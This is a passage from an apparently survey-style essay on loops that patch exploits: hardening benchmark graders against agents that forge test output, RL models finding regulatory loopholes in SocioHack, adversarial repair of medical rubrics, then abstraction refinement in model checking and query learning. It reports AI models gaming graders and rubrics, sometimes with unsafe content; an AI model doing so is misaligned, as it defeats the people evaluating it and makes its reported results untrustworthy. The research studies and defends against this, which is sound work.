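Wang, Li and colleagues conclude that the best predictor of whether patches held was whether the grader's data came from a process or container outside the agent's control. The patches to SWE-bench Pro, one of their two software-fixing benchmarks, moved the reading of test results outside the container, among other changes, and left 23 per cent of tasks exploitable. The patches to the other, SWE-bench Verified, still relied on output that the agent could forge, and left 80 per cent exploitable. The benchmarks differ in other ways, so this comparison alone doesn't prove that isolation caused the gap.

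*Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* provides a cleaner test because it removed one part of the loop at a time on the same 102 tasks. The figures are again for Opus 5.

| Version of the loop | Known exploits | Attacks without the code | Attacks with the code | Honest solutions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 5.2% | 12.1% | 63.1% | 91.2% |
| Grader not isolated | 82.0% | 33.3% | 92.8% | 91.2% |
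| Hacker can't read the grader | 15.7% | 25.8% | 91.2% | 93.8% |
| No check on the patches | 4.9% | 7.5% | 57.5% | 71.2% |

Without isolation, 15 rounds of patching had little effect on the known exploits. Isolation helps because the agent can then influence the verdict only through the files it submits. That leaves far fewer kinds of exploit to find, and the agent can't undo patches to the grader.

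Shared code also mattered on KernelBench. The grader Zhong and colleagues used for their tests contained patches from 13 other tasks and none from its own, so a hundred loops had in effect been searching the same program. Sharing patches reduced the success rate of Gemini's known exploits from 52 to 6 per cent when the hacker couldn't read the code, but only from 2 per cent to zero when it could.

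Sharing patches between tasks also spreads mistakes. In round 11, the fixer on the tested task happened to try an honest solution, saw it fail and narrowed the patch that had blocked it. The share of honest solutions that passed rose from zero to 94 per cent for Gemini, but only to 22 per cent for Opus, which wrote its programs in a different style. Over the next two rounds, the fixer copied the broad patch back from other tasks, and both figures returned to zero.

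A loop also needs an easy and reliable way to tell a good patch from a bad one. The loop in the last row of the table accepted patches without checking them. It stopped more attacks than the complete loop, but its patches also caused honest solutions to fail. The complete loop has a reviewer read each patch, replays every stored honest solution against the new grader, and has a fresh solver attempt the task. In one case, a patch passed all 11 stored solutions, but the fresh solver wrote a program that needed a file the patch blocked. The loop rejected the patch, and the fixer corrected it.

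A language model's judgement is a poor substitute for running the code. In *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, Rajan (2026) had a model write new tests for tasks from SWE-bench Verified whose existing tests accepted wrong answers. When run, 62 per cent of the new tests rejected the correct solution. A second model judged whether the tests blocked the exploits and reported seven exploitable tasks as repaired, but only one was. Such mistakes are easy to catch when there is a known correct solution to run, but graders written in words, such as rubrics, have no equivalent check.

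### Stronger attackers and graders used in training

Isolation doesn't help when the tests are too weak. Rajan looked for programs that passed a task's tests but behaved differently from the correct solution. On the same 49 tasks, an attack by Claude Sonnet 4 found such programs for 22 per cent, and one by the newer Sonnet 5.5 found them for 58 per cent. Some of the differences are harmless, and counting only those on inputs that the task description mentions lowers the figures to 8 and 22 per cent. By either measure, the newer model found exploits for more than twice as many tasks, with the same tests.

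Repairs by human engineers also leave exploitable flaws. The maintainers of SWE-bench Pro spent 404 engineer-hours on a second version, repairing or removing 480 of the 731 tasks. Rajan then sampled 100 tasks from the new version, and a single round of attacks succeeded on 23.

Model developers have begun running such loops on their training tasks. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a report on a language model, describes an attacking agent that tried known exploits and searched for new ones until it could find none that worked in any of the environments. The developers still audited the model's behaviour throughout training. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes grading solutions in a separate environment, then having a second model examine those that passed and give zero reward to any it judges to be exploits.

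Both approaches depend on an attacker or a judge that can recognise the exploits the model in training has found. Anthropic writes that this kind of cheating becomes harder to reduce in training as models advance, and that it has renewed its efforts to fix some environments that encourage cheating and remove others.

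## Rules and rubrics patched in words

When a benchmark grader is a program, whoever patches it can test the patch by running a correct solution. Regulations and marking schemes are written in words, so someone has to judge whether a new sentence blocks an exploit, whether it also blocks honest behaviour, and whether the next exploit is really new. In two experiments from 2026, language models did nearly all of this judging. One experiment counted the exploits found after each patch, and the other measured how much the exploits gained.

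### Regulations without their amendments

Liu and colleagues built SocioHack, a collection of 72 simulated regulatory settings, for their experiment. Thirty-two come from real regulations, with the amendments that later closed their loopholes removed. A language model wrote another 20 around planted loopholes, and the last 20 are versions of those settings placed in invented worlds.

The model in training reads a regulation, the scoring rules and the patches so far, and writes a plan in ordinary prose. Nobody asks it to look for loopholes. A second model, Gemini 3 Flash, acts as the simulator. It translates the plan into a selection from a fixed list of actions, works out their effects from a written description, and awards outcome points. The model in training sees neither the list nor the description. Each round then runs as follows:

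1. A plan that breaks a patch or is malformed earns no reward.
2. Any other plan earns 0.5, or 1 if it beats the best score so far.
3. The loop ranks these valid plans by outcome points and adds a bonus, from 0 for the lowest to 1 for the highest.
4. A language model turns each loophole that worked into a written prohibition, which joins the text for the next round.

Suppose the best score so far is 250, and a batch of four plans contains one that breaks a patch and three valid ones that score 100, 200 and 300. The plan that breaks the patch earns a reward of 0, and the others earn 0.5, 1 and 2. If the three valid plans had scored only 1, 2 and 3, they would still have earned 0.5, 1 and 1.5. So once the highest-scoring loopholes are closed, training pushes almost as hard towards small ones.

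Over ten rounds, the model's strategies matched 61 per cent of the real amendments. Sampling the same number of plans at once, with no patches or training between rounds, matched 54 per cent, so the model could find most of these loopholes without repeated patching and training. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 460*, calls the model's success "totally unsurprising" because the tasks mainly test capability.

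### From ten rounds to a hundred

The longer runs say more about whether patching ends. Liu and colleagues extended training to 100 rounds in five of the real-world settings.

| Setting | Loopholes found | Patches at the end | Round with the highest score | Plans that passed in the last round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US federal procurement | 46 | 42 | 50 | 0% |
| Airline tickets | 65 | 54 | 0 | 17% |
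| NBA salary cap | 12 | 12 | 36 | 0% |
| Drug patents | 64 | 58 | 12 | 0% |
| Credit cards | 32 | 32 | 1 | 0% |

In three settings the highest score came by round 12, but loopholes kept accumulating throughout the run. The average ranged from about one loophole every eight rounds for the salary cap to two every three rounds for airline tickets. Later plans scored lower, but many reused the same mechanism in wording closer to that of the patches.

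According to Liu and colleagues, many patches forbade the visible wording of an exploit but left its mechanism intact, which allows the near-copies that the nearest-unblocked-strategy argument predicts. A language-model judge rated the patches as narrow and only moderately good at closing the wider family of exploits. Heavier penalties in the scoring rules did little better. When they were multiplied by 20, the model took longer to find its first loophole but still found most of the historical ones.

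Two further tests measured how hard the loopholes are to close. In the first, a language model estimated how many independent patches each loophole would need. The estimates were about the same for loopholes from reinforcement learning and those from an evolutionary search, in which a language model combined and altered plans. The second test pooled the strategies from all methods and closed the most common remaining loophole in each of five rounds. Strategies from reinforcement learning survived markedly longer. Many of the evolutionary strategies looked independent but were probably variants of one another, so a single patch could eliminate several.

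The optimizer also carried over what it had learned, as Eurisko did between tournaments. At its best point in training, a model trained only on the real regulations found over 15 percentage points more of the planted loopholes than models trained on the settings where they were planted.

### How much of this the set-up explains

Because SocioHack's simulator stays frozen, a reworded plan that gets past the prohibitions earns as much as a banned one if Gemini translates both into the same actions. Real legislators can also change how much an action earns, for instance by taxing it, but the experiment allows only prohibitions, which makes it easier for an exploit's mechanism to survive. The patches could still be broad, since a prohibition can cover a whole class of actions.

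Some of the 65 airline loopholes may be the same actions described differently, and the total depends on when two descriptions count as different loopholes. Plans draw on a fixed list of actions. If the list has ten actions, there are at most 1,024 possible selections, and banning them one at a time would eventually exhaust them, but bans written in prose have no such limit because there is always another way to word a plan.

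Gemini scored the plans in training and afterwards judged which strategies survived the patches, so training may have favoured wording that Gemini rates highly. To test this, Liu and colleagues showed the policy model pairs of plans and asked which one the simulator would score higher. The policy model was right 53.7 per cent of the time and mostly chose whichever plan came first. An optimizer can exploit a judge without being able to predict it, so this result does not rule out the problem, although Liu and colleagues take it as evidence against it. For example, selection favoured those of Ofria's digital organisms that passed his replication test, even though they could not predict the test.

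Human annotators checked some of Gemini's judgements. Liu and colleagues describe the agreement between them as moderate in one place, but elsewhere report that Gemini and the annotators agreed on 93 of 100 pairs of strategies and amendments. In three of the other seven pairs, Gemini counted a plan as an exploit although it did what the amendment required. Annotators also accepted most of Gemini's translations of plans into actions. Neither check covers whether late plans were correctly judged to be new loopholes, old ones reworded or compliant, and the long runs depend on that judgement.

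The zeros in the table's last column mark four settings where no plan passed in the final round, presumably because every plan broke at least one patch. The patches may finally have blocked every exploit the model could come up with, or they may have become so broad that they blocked honest plans too. The loops that harden benchmark graders use an honest solver to distinguish these cases, but SocioHack's loop doesn't have one.

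### The lead of an exploit over an honest answer

Dai, Liu and colleagues (2026) made such a comparison part of their loop in *Recursive Reward Improvement via Adversarial Meta-Prompt Evolution*. They trained models on open-ended medical tasks with no answer key, such as writing a discharge summary. A language model writes each task along with a rubric, a list of criteria that each add or subtract up to ten points. A judge model checks which criteria an answer meets. Apart from an adjustment for length, the score is the points earned divided by the positive points available.

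Before a task goes into training, an adversary model reads the rubric and writes an exploit, an answer that aims to meet the most criteria with the least real use to a reader. The adversary also writes an honest answer, this time with the rubric hidden. The exploit's lead is its score minus the honest answer's score, and the adversary wins unless the honest answer is at least 0.20 ahead. If the adversary wins, a model rewrites the task and rubric, and the loop keeps the rewrite only if a new exploit has a smaller lead. After at most two rounds, the task goes into training even if the adversary still wins.

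For one of the trained models, the loop repaired 2,796 tasks in this way. The mean lead fell from 0.43 to 0.01, and the share of tasks where the honest answer was ahead rose from 0.1 per cent to 33 per cent.

A second kind of repair happens during training. When the highest-scoring answer loses to a lower-scoring one in a comparison that ignores the rubric, the loop adds criteria to the rubric and attacks it again. In 247 of 293 cases (84 per cent), the attack after the first repair found a new exploit.

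These 293 cases come from a later stage, after different repairs from those that preceded the fall from 0.43 to 0.01. But the earlier stage alone shows the same combination. After its repairs, the adversary still won on 78 per cent of tasks, although its mean lead was almost zero. This is partly because the adversary wins unless the honest answer is 0.20 ahead, which happened on only 22 per cent of tasks. An exploit that scores 0.50 against an honest 0.60 therefore counts as a win, even though a model trained on that rubric would score higher by answering honestly.

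### Why exploits can continue while their gains shrink

One task was to write a teaching summary about injuries to the joint between the collarbone and the breastbone. The exploit earned all 19 positive points in the rubric, while a better answer scored 0.47, or about nine points. The repair added a six-point criterion requiring a specific consequence of bone moving backwards into the chest, which the better answer gave and the exploit did not.

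Without the length adjustment, the exploit now scores 19/25 (0.76) and the better answer 15/25 (0.60), so the exploit's lead has fallen from 0.53 to 0.16. A second criterion of the same kind would put the better answer ahead, 0.68 to 0.61. A new exploit can recover the lost points by stating the missing facts, but it then contains more of what a reader needs. About four-fifths of the criteria added during training rewarded content in this way.

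An answer can also exploit a rubric by including the right facts along with something false. Dai and colleagues classified 12,147 exploit cases from training on medical, legal, financial and scientific tasks. In a third of them, the winning answer contained wrong or unsafe content that no criterion penalized. A rubric that only requires more facts would miss these cases.

Whether such a loop ends in practice depends on how much each patch reduces the lead of the best remaining exploit. Suppose that lead starts at 0.40, the tolerance is 0.01, and there is always another exploit. If each patch halves the lead, it falls below the tolerance after six patches. If each patch removes only 1 per cent of the lead, as a ban on one near-copy might, it takes 368. Both loops produce one exploit per round, so counting exploits would not distinguish them.

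### How small the remaining gain is

The exploits led by 0.01 on average, but an optimizer searches for the best exploit it can find. The honest answer led by at least 0.20 on 22 per cent of the tasks, which pulled the average down. On the two-thirds of tasks where the exploits still led or tied, their lead must therefore have averaged at least 0.08, and some leads were presumably much larger.

The loop also chose rewrites using the same measurements that produced the 0.01. When an attack happened to go badly, the rewrite looked better than it was, so a new attack on the finished rubrics would probably have had a larger lead. Every adopted rewrite reduced the lead because the loop adopted only those that did.

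The comparison also depends on the honest answer being good. In 14 per cent of the exploit cases, a correct answer lost points because the rubric was wrong or out of date, or because it insisted on one of several acceptable conventions. If the model that writes the honest answer makes the same mistake as the rubric, the measured lead will not reveal it.

Rubrics written by physicians provide a more independent test. On 525 tasks with such rubrics, a model trained with the full loop scored 0.533, and one trained without the adversary scored 0.506. The gain is small, and chance differences between training runs may account for some of it.

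Dai and colleagues also tried to prevent exploits in future rubrics. A language model wrote a memo summarizing what the known exploits had in common, for use by the model that writes the rubrics. By its seventeenth version, the memo included instructions to avoid verbs such as "mentions" and "discusses", which an answer can satisfy by naming a topic, and to require claims that are true or false. This resembles Armstrong's suggestion of learning what a set of patches has in common, except that here the lesson goes to the model that writes the rubrics.

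### Prohibitions and changes to the score

SocioHack patches the rules, whereas the rubric repairs patch the score so that answers with more substance score higher than empty ones. This probably explains much of the difference between the two results, but the experiments also measured different things. The later SocioHack plans scored lower than the earlier ones, so their gains may have been shrinking too. The rubric loop stopped after at most two rounds of rewriting before training, and its mean lead might have levelled off above zero for the exploits that were hardest to patch.

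The two training methods also respond differently to a small gain. The rubric experiment reinforces an answer by the amount its score exceeds its group's average, so a lead of 0.01 has little effect. SocioHack rewards rank, so the best plan in a batch gets the full bonus however little it gains, and the loop can keep collecting loopholes that are hardly worth using. Many of the 64 loopholes in the drug-patent setting could gain nothing, which can't be ruled out without an honest plan's score for comparison.

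## Abstraction refinement in model checking

In the experiments with regulations and rubrics, a language model judged whether an exploit was real, and it could be wrong. Engineers who verify circuits and software use a patching loop in which they determine this by calculation. For some systems, they can also prove that the loop ends.

A model checker searches every state a system can reach for one that breaks a stated rule, such as "nobody reads a file while someone else is writing to it". A state is the values of all the system's variables at one moment. The search is hard because there can be so many states. A circuit with 500 latches, each storing one bit, has up to 2⁵⁰⁰ states, or about 3 × 10¹⁵⁰. Clarke, Grumberg and colleagues (2003) recount in *Counterexample-Guided Abstraction Refinement for Symbolic Model Checking* that compact ways of storing sets of states let researchers check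 some systems with 10²⁰ states and later 10¹²⁰, but large industrial designs remained a problem.

Engineers therefore check an abstract model, which merges many states into one group and ignores the differences between them. Counterexample-guided abstraction refinement (CEGAR) starts with a crude abstract model and refines it only where it causes a false alarm. The version that Clarke, Grumberg and colleagues (2000) present in *Counterexample-Guided Abstraction Refinement* has four steps:

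1. Merge. Sort the states into groups. Draw an arrow from one group to another if any state in the first can lead to any state in the second.
2. Search. Look for a path along the arrows from a starting group to a forbidden one. If there is none, the real system obeys the rule, and the loop stops.
3. Check. Replay the path on the real system. Begin with the real starting states, follow every transition into the next group on the path, and carry on. If any states are left at the end, the violation is real, and the loop stops.
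4. Split. If no states are left at some point, the path is spurious, meaning that it exists only in the abstract model. Go to the last group the replay reached, separate the states it reached there from the others, and return to step 2.

The abstract model corresponds to the simulator, a spurious path to an exploit, and a split to a patch. In model checking, any path that breaks the rule is called a "counterexample", whether real or spurious, but only a spurious one shows that the model is wrong.

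Clarke and colleagues use the example of a traffic light that changes from red to green to yellow and back to red. If the abstract model merges green and yellow into "go", it has an arrow from "go" to itself, because green leads to yellow. A search for a run in which the light never returns to red then finds a path that starts at red and repeats "go" forever. Replaying this path on the real light fails at the third "go", because the light is red again by then.

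### Eight states by hand

A counter holds a number from 0 to 7. It starts at 0 and adds 2 at each step, with 8 wrapping round to 0 and 9 to 1. It must never reach 7. It never does, because it visits only even numbers, but the loop has to establish that. In this example, the loop starts with the numbers divided into three groups.

| Round | Groups | Path to 7 | Where the replay fails | Split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
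| 1 | {0,1,2,3} {4,5,6} {7} | {0,1,2,3} → {4,5,6} → {7} | 0 leads to 2, not into {4,5,6} | 0 from 1, 2, 3 |
| 2 | {0} {1,2,3} {4,5,6} {7} | {0} → {1,2,3} → {4,5,6} → {7} | 4 leads to 6, not to 7 | 4 from 5, 6 |
| 3 | {0} {1,2,3} {4} {5,6} {7} | {0} → {1,2,3} → {5,6} → {7} | 2 leads to 4, not into {5,6} | 2 from 1, 3 |
| 4 | {0} {2} {1,3} {4} {5,6} {7} | {0} → {2} → {4} → {5,6} → {7} | 6 leads to 0, not to 7 | 6 from 5 |
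| 5 | {0} {2} {1,3} {4} {5} {6} {7} | None | | |

In the second round, the arrow from {1,2,3} to {4,5,6} exists because 2 leads to 4 and 3 leads to 5, and the arrow from {4,5,6} to {7} exists because 5 leads to 7. Each arrow is a step the counter can take from some state, but no run that starts at 0 can follow them all. In the fifth round, following the arrows from {0} leads only to {2}, {4}, {6} and back to {0}, which proves the rule without the loop having to separate 1 from 3.

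### Why the loop ends in a finite system

Suppose a replay fails at some group. The group contains at least one state that the replay reached. It also contains at least one state that leads into the next group on the path, because otherwise there would be no arrow between the two groups. No state is of both kinds, or the replay would have continued. So the split divides the group into two nonempty parts, which adds at least one group.

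Every group contains at least one state and no state belongs to two groups, so a system with n states can have at most n groups. A loop that starts with k groups can therefore make at most n − k splits, which is fewer than n. For the counter, this allows five splits, and the loop used four. If every group shrinks to a single state, the abstract model is identical to the real system and has no spurious paths.

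Like the proof for the double oracle algorithm, this one works by counting possibilities that the loop can use up only once, and it has the same weakness. With a 32-bit counter and similar starting groups, the loop would need exactly 2³¹ splits, or about 2.1 billion. Each replay follows one even number at a time, so each split separates one even number from the odd ones, and proving the rule requires separating them all. Yet an abstract model with two groups, even and odd, would be enough to prove the rule in the first round.

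In practice the number of splits can also be tiny. Clarke and colleagues tested their method on a Fujitsu multimedia processor with about 500 latches, which put the theoretical limit at around 10¹⁵⁰ splits. The loop made three splits and ended at step 3 by finding a real, previously unnoticed bug. Two other model checkers had failed on the same design, even though Fujitsu's engineers had already simplified it by hand from 61,500 lines of code to about 10,600.

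Good starting groups probably explain much of this. The method groups states by which conditions in the design they satisfy. For example, if a program has two variables, x and y, that range from 0 to 2, and it tests only whether x = y, x < y and y = 2, the nine pairs of values form five groups. The choice of split matters too. Clarke and colleagues prove that finding the split that adds the fewest groups is NP-hard, meaning no fast solution is known, so they use a quicker method that may add more groups than necessary.

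### A program that the loop never finishes checking

A program can have infinitely many states if its variables can hold any whole number. Model checkers then group states by predicates, which are statements such as "x = 0" that are true or false in each state. With n predicates, each point in the program has at most 2ⁿ groups, and a patch adds predicates instead of splitting a group directly.

Abstraction refinement often works well. Le Goues's lecture slides, *Software Model Checking and Counter-example Guided Abstraction Refinement*, give the example of a program that must never release a lock it doesn't hold. The program takes the lock and copies the variable "new" to "old". In some cases it then releases the lock and adds 1 to "new". It repeats these steps until the two variables are equal, and then releases the lock. If the abstract model tracks only whether the program holds the lock,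 the search finds a path that releases the lock twice in a row. That path is spurious because the program has just changed "new", so it can't leave the loop. Adding the predicate "new = old" to the model is enough to prove that the program never releases a lock it doesn't hold.

Jhala and McMillan (2006) give an equally short program that defeats this method in *A Practical and Complete Approach to Predicate Refinement*. The program copies i to x and j to y, then subtracts 1 from both x and y until x is 0. The property to verify is that if i and j were equal, y must now be 0. This holds because, in that case, x and y start equal and decrease together.

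A spurious path that goes through the program's loop once can produce the predicates x = i, y = j, x = i − 1 and y = j − 1. With these, the abstract model can track x and y for one iteration, but after that it loses track of them and allows y to end with a wrong value. The next spurious path goes through the loop twice and adds x = i − 2 and y = j − 2, and the sequence continues forever. Each patch is correct and removes the path that prompted it, but it covers only one number of iterations.

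Jhala and McMillan point out that the proof needs only the fact that x = y whenever i = j. The relation x − i = y − j would also work, since it means that both variables have fallen by the same amount, which is true after any number of laps. No finite list of facts about particular laps implies this relation. The bans on individual ship designs in the Eurisko example failed in the same way, although in model checking the patches come from a sound logical analysis of each failure. On a real computer, whole numbers have a limited size, so the refinement might end, but possibly after billions of rounds.

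No refinement method can guarantee that the loop ends with a correct verdict for every program, because no algorithm can decide in all cases whether a program obeys its rule (the problem is undecidable). Ball, Podelski and Rajamani (2002) note in *Relative Completeness of Abstraction Refinement for Software Model Checking* that such methods can always be made to end when the program breaks its rule, since a real violation takes a finite number of steps and a systematic search will reach it. With such a search, only a correct program can keep the loop running for ever. But a loop that is still running doesn't show that the program is correct, because the next round might find a violation.

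### Restricting the patches

Jhala and McMillan make their loop end by limiting which predicates a patch may use. At level k, predicates may contain only numbers up to k, so each level has finitely many predicates. The loop starts at level 0. When it finds a spurious path, it searches the current level for predicates that rule out the path. If there are none, it moves up a level.

Suppose some finite set of predicates is enough to prove the rule. All of them appear by some level m. The loop never goes above level m, because the predicates there can rule out every spurious path. Each round either adds a new predicate from a finite supply or moves up a level, so the loop must end.

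In the example, level 0 doesn't allow the number 1, so the patch can't use x = i − 1. It has to use something more general, like x = y, and the proof succeeds at level 0.

Jhala and McMillan tried restricting the predicates on 13 small programs they had written to be difficult. Two existing model checkers verified none, and a third, Blast, verified eight. With restricted predicates, Blast verified 12, each in under 30 seconds. The remaining program needed a predicate containing the number 200, and Blast ran out of time before it reached level 200.

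The guarantee depends on some allowed set of predicates being enough for the proof. For example, one short program fills a list with zeros and then checks that every entry is zero. Proving it correct requires a statement about all the entries up to a certain point. Predicates about single entries can't express that, so no level is high enough. Even when some level is enough, searching a level completely can take a lot of computation, so *Relaxed Stratification* (Terauchi and Unno, 2015) loosens the restriction.

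### Comparing the loop with an ideal rival

No method can finish on every correct program, so Ball and colleagues instead ask whether refinement succeeds at least whenever a certain idealised method would. That method collects states step by step and sometimes drops a condition to avoid running forever, for example by replacing "x is between 0 and n" with "x is at least 0". An imaginary oracle always picks the best condition to drop.

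They prove that refinement matches this ideal if it works backward from the error, but not if it works forward from the start. In their example, a program sets x to 0 and then adds 1 to it for as long as x is not negative, so it never stops. Later code could reach an error only if y were both equal to 25 and not equal to 25. Forward refinement adds x = 0, x = 1, x = 2 and so on, and never gets past the first loop. Backward refinement reaches the contradiction about y and finishes in four rounds. This result shows that two refinement loops with the same search and the same real system can differ in whether they end, purely because of where their patches come from. It doesn't guarantee that refinement ends, because the oracle can fail too.

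### Orderings that rule out endless searches

Some infinite systems have an ordering that can guarantee a search will end. In a well-quasi-ordering, every infinite sequence contains an item at least as large as some earlier one. Pairs of whole numbers have this property if one pair counts as at least as large as another when each of its numbers is at least as large as the corresponding number in the other pair. Suppose a search never records a pair at least as large as one it already has. After (1, 1), every new pair must contain a zero. The next might be (0, 1000), then (0, 999), and so on. The search must eventually end, though nobody can say beforehand how long it will take.

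*Constrained Monotonic Abstraction* (Abdulla, Chen and colleagues, 2010) uses abstraction refinement to check systems with any number of identical processes, such as programs that share a file. A state records how many processes are reading, writing or idle, along with the values of any shared variables. The abstract model lets a larger state do anything a smaller one can. A backward search from the forbidden states then needs to record only the smallest states it finds, so it always ends.

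This abstraction also creates spurious paths. Suppose two processes are reading a file and a shared counter is correctly set to 2. The abstract model may treat the counter as 1. When one reader leaves, the counter drops to 0 and the file unlocks, so a writer can enter while the other reader is still there. The patch defines a set of states that can no longer use the transitions of smaller states outside the set.

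Abdulla and colleagues prove that the ordering keeps its property after every patch, so each round ends, but they don't prove that the number of rounds is finite. They tested eight systems with each of two programs for calculating the patches. Of the 16 runs, 14 succeeded after one to four refinements, and in the other two the refinement didn't finish. Both of those systems passed with the other program.

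An infinite system may also have a grouping that makes the proof easy, as even and odd did for the counter. *Abstraction and Counterexample-Guided Refinement in Model Checking of Hybrid Systems* (Clarke, Fehnker and colleagues, 2003) illustrates this with a puzzle by Douglas Hofstadter. A player starts with the string MI and tries to produce MU. Each move can add a U after a final I, double everything after the M, replace III with U, or delete UU. The number of I's starts at one, and each move leaves it unchanged, doubles it or reduces it by three, so it is never a multiple of three. MU has no I's, and zero is a multiple of three, so the player can never produce MU.

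The loop ends after one split if the abstract model groups strings by the remainder when the number of I's is divided by three, but it never ends if each split follows exactly which strings the moves can produce. The less precise patch works here because the remainder is the only fact that matters, but a person had to notice that.

### Loops that must eventually stop

*Infinite-state Liveness Checking with rlive* (Cimatti, Griggio and colleagues, 2025) applies refinement to rules about what must eventually happen, such as a system settling into a safe state for good. A violation of such a rule is an endless path. Suppose a program loop reduces x on every pass and continues only while x is above 0. Depending on x's starting value, the loop can run for any finite number of passes, so ruling out particular numbers of passes would never be enough. The method can add a different kind of patch,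 which records that x falls on every pass and can't fall below zero, and so rules out an endless run from any starting value.

Cimatti and colleagues' method solved 613 of 835 test problems, with a limit of 20 minutes each, compared with 591 for the best earlier method. Both methods failed on 188 of the problems. Cimatti and colleagues acknowledge that refinement may fail to find a useful patch or may keep producing patches forever. In one of their examples, a program subtracts 1 from x, adds 1 and subtracts 1 again on each pass through its loop. The program must stop, since x falls by 1 per pass, but their method can't prove this because x rises partway through each pass.

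### A car beside a canal

Hybrid systems combine a computer's separate modes with continuous physics. Clarke, Fehnker and colleagues give the example of a car driving at a speed of 2 along a road 2 units wide, with a 1-unit border between the road's left edge and a canal. The car starts somewhere on the road, heading at most 45 degrees to either side. If it crosses onto the left border, a controller turns it right by 45 degrees per unit of time, and on the right border the controller turns it left at the same rate. Once the car is back on the road, the controller straightens it out. The car must never enter the canal.

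The first abstract model groups states by the controller's mode, with the starting states in a separate group. It leaves out the physics, so the search finds a path from the road to the left border and into the canal. To replay this path, the model checker has to compute where the car can go from infinitely many positions and angles. Here the answer is easy to confirm by hand. A car that crosses onto the border at 45 degrees is parallel to the road after one unit of time, having moved another (8/π)(1 − cos 45°), or about 0.75 units, to the left. That is less than the border's width of 1, so the path is spurious. The loop separates the border states that the car can reach from those it can't, and removes the arrow from the reachable ones to the canal.

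The next path goes from the road to the right border, then across to the left border and into the canal while the controller is straightening the car. This path is also spurious, because by the same arithmetic a car that left the road at 45 degrees ends up driving straight ahead, about a quarter of a unit right of the middle.

For most equations of motion, a computer can't calculate the reachable states exactly, so the method calculates a larger set guaranteed to contain them. It starts with a quick estimate and uses a slower, tighter one where needed. Because the set is larger, the check in step 3 can fail to recognise a spurious path, and the loop can get stuck without finding either a proof or a real violation. Clarke, Fehnker and colleagues argue that if the estimate is tight, such a path means the real system comes very close to breaking the rule, and they suggest redesigning the system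 to give it a larger safety margin. An engineer can change a car's controller to suit the model in this way, but can't change the laws of physics.

### Two differences from patching a simulator

An abstract model over-approximates the real system, meaning it includes everything the system can do and some things it can't. Its errors can therefore cause false alarms but can't hide a violation, so a proof is sound no matter how many rounds of refinement came before it. The model checker also covers every path through the abstract model, so a stronger search would find nothing more. An ordinary simulator can err in both directions. It may let a box jump into a robot's hand, and it may leave out a way for the robot to fall over. A search that finds no failures in such a simulator therefore doesn't prove that the real robot has none. A similar guarantee for a world model would require the model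 to over-approximate the real world.

The second difference is that the real system is available as an exact formal object, such as a program's code or a circuit's design. The replay in step 3 is a calculation that covers every real run along a path at once, and for a finite system its result is certain. The formal object is therefore like the ideal teacher in learning theory, who either accepts a learner's model or returns a counterexample. When Amigo and colleagues tested a policy on their humanoid robot, each trial showed only what happened on that occasion. Model checking has the same problem when its results are applied beyond the formal object. The equations for the car don't account for ice on the road, so a proof based on them doesn't cover it.

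## How many counterexamples a learner can need

Model checking gives a learner something close to an ideal teacher, and learning theorists have worked out how many corrections a learner might need from such a teacher.

*Queries and Concept Learning* (Angluin, 1988) defines the exchange between learner and teacher as an equivalence query. The learner proposes a hypothesis from a known list, which may be infinite. If the hypothesis is exactly right, the teacher says yes. Otherwise the teacher returns a counterexample, a case where the hypothesis and the truth disagree. In one of Angluin's examples, a learner is working out which poker hands beat which, and proposes that a hand wins whenever it contains two or three cards of equal value. The teacher could refute this with a pair of twos that loses to a pair of jacks. Because the teacher may choose any counterexample, a bound on the number of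 queries has to hold even when the teacher chooses the least helpful ones.

In a patching loop, the simulator is the hypothesis, an exploit is a counterexample and the patched simulator is the next hypothesis. *Learning from Equivalence Queries, Revisited* (Braverman, Livni and colleagues, 2026) uses equivalence queries as a simple model of how developers deploy an AI system, wait for users to flag a failure and update it. The bounds below assume that one of the hypotheses is exactly true.

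### An automaton, one state at a time

A finite automaton is a machine with a fixed number of internal states. It reads a string of letters, moves from state to state as it goes, and accepts or rejects the string depending on where it ends up. Angluin's algorithm for learning such a machine, called L*, also uses membership queries, in which the learner picks a string and asks whether the machine accepts it. For a simulator, a membership query would be an experiment on the real system. *Exactly Learning Regular Languages Using Membership and Equivalence Queries*, a set of Oxford lecture notes, presents the algorithm in roughly these steps:

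1. Start with one known state, the one the machine is in before it reads anything.
2. For each known state and each letter, use membership queries to find out which known state comes next. If the machine then behaves like none of them, add a new state.
3. Propose the resulting automaton. If the teacher says yes, stop.
4. Otherwise, trace the counterexample through the proposed automaton and find a letter where it moves to the wrong state. The real machine reaches a new state there. Add it, along with the rest of the string, which distinguishes it from the state the learner had confused it with. Return to step 2.

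The notes give the example of a machine that reads a's and b's and accepts a string if the number of b's is 3, 7, 11 and so on. The learner's first automaton has one state and rejects everything, so the teacher returns "bbb". The second has two states and still rejects everything, so the first patch has not fixed the case that prompted it, and the teacher can return "bbb" again. The second counterexample reveals a third state, the learner finds the fourth with its own queries, and its third proposal is correct.

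Every counterexample reveals at least one new state. The learner adds a state only after some test has distinguished it from all the others, so it never lists more states than the smallest correct automaton has. If that automaton has m states, the loop ends within m proposals. With 1,000 states and a two-letter alphabet, the learner makes at most 1,000 proposals, but it may also need about three million membership queries.

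Angluin (1990) proves in *Negative Results for Equivalence Queries* that with equivalence queries alone, no algorithm learns every finite automaton in polynomial time, meaning time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. The teacher can keep finding counterexamples that each rule out the proposed automaton but only a tiny fraction of the alternatives. Someone who patches a simulator using only the exploits that an optimizer finds is similarly limited. Experiments around each exploit could show how far the error extends.

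### Halving the possibilities

*Learning Quickly When Irrelevant Attributes Abound* (Littlestone, 1988) counts mistakes instead of queries. The learner sees cases one at a time and predicts the answer to each before finding out whether the prediction was right. A mistake bound is a number of mistakes the learner will never exceed, whichever hypothesis is true and whatever order the cases come in. It also limits the number of counterexamples, since each is a case the learner's current model gets wrong.

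The halving algorithm keeps every hypothesis that fits the cases so far and predicts whatever the majority of them predict. When it makes a mistake, at least half of the remaining hypotheses were wrong too, and it discards them. If it starts with N hypotheses, at most N/2ᵏ are left after k mistakes. The true hypothesis is always among them, so N/2ᵏ is at least 1, and the algorithm makes at most log₂ N mistakes.

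This limits how many mistakes the learner makes but not when it makes them. As Littlestone points out, the teacher could repeat one easy case any number of times before presenting a hard one. A learner that can make at most ten mistakes and has made nine may go a very long time before the tenth. In a patching loop, a long period without new exploits doesn't reduce the number of corrections that may still be necessary.

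### Mistake trees

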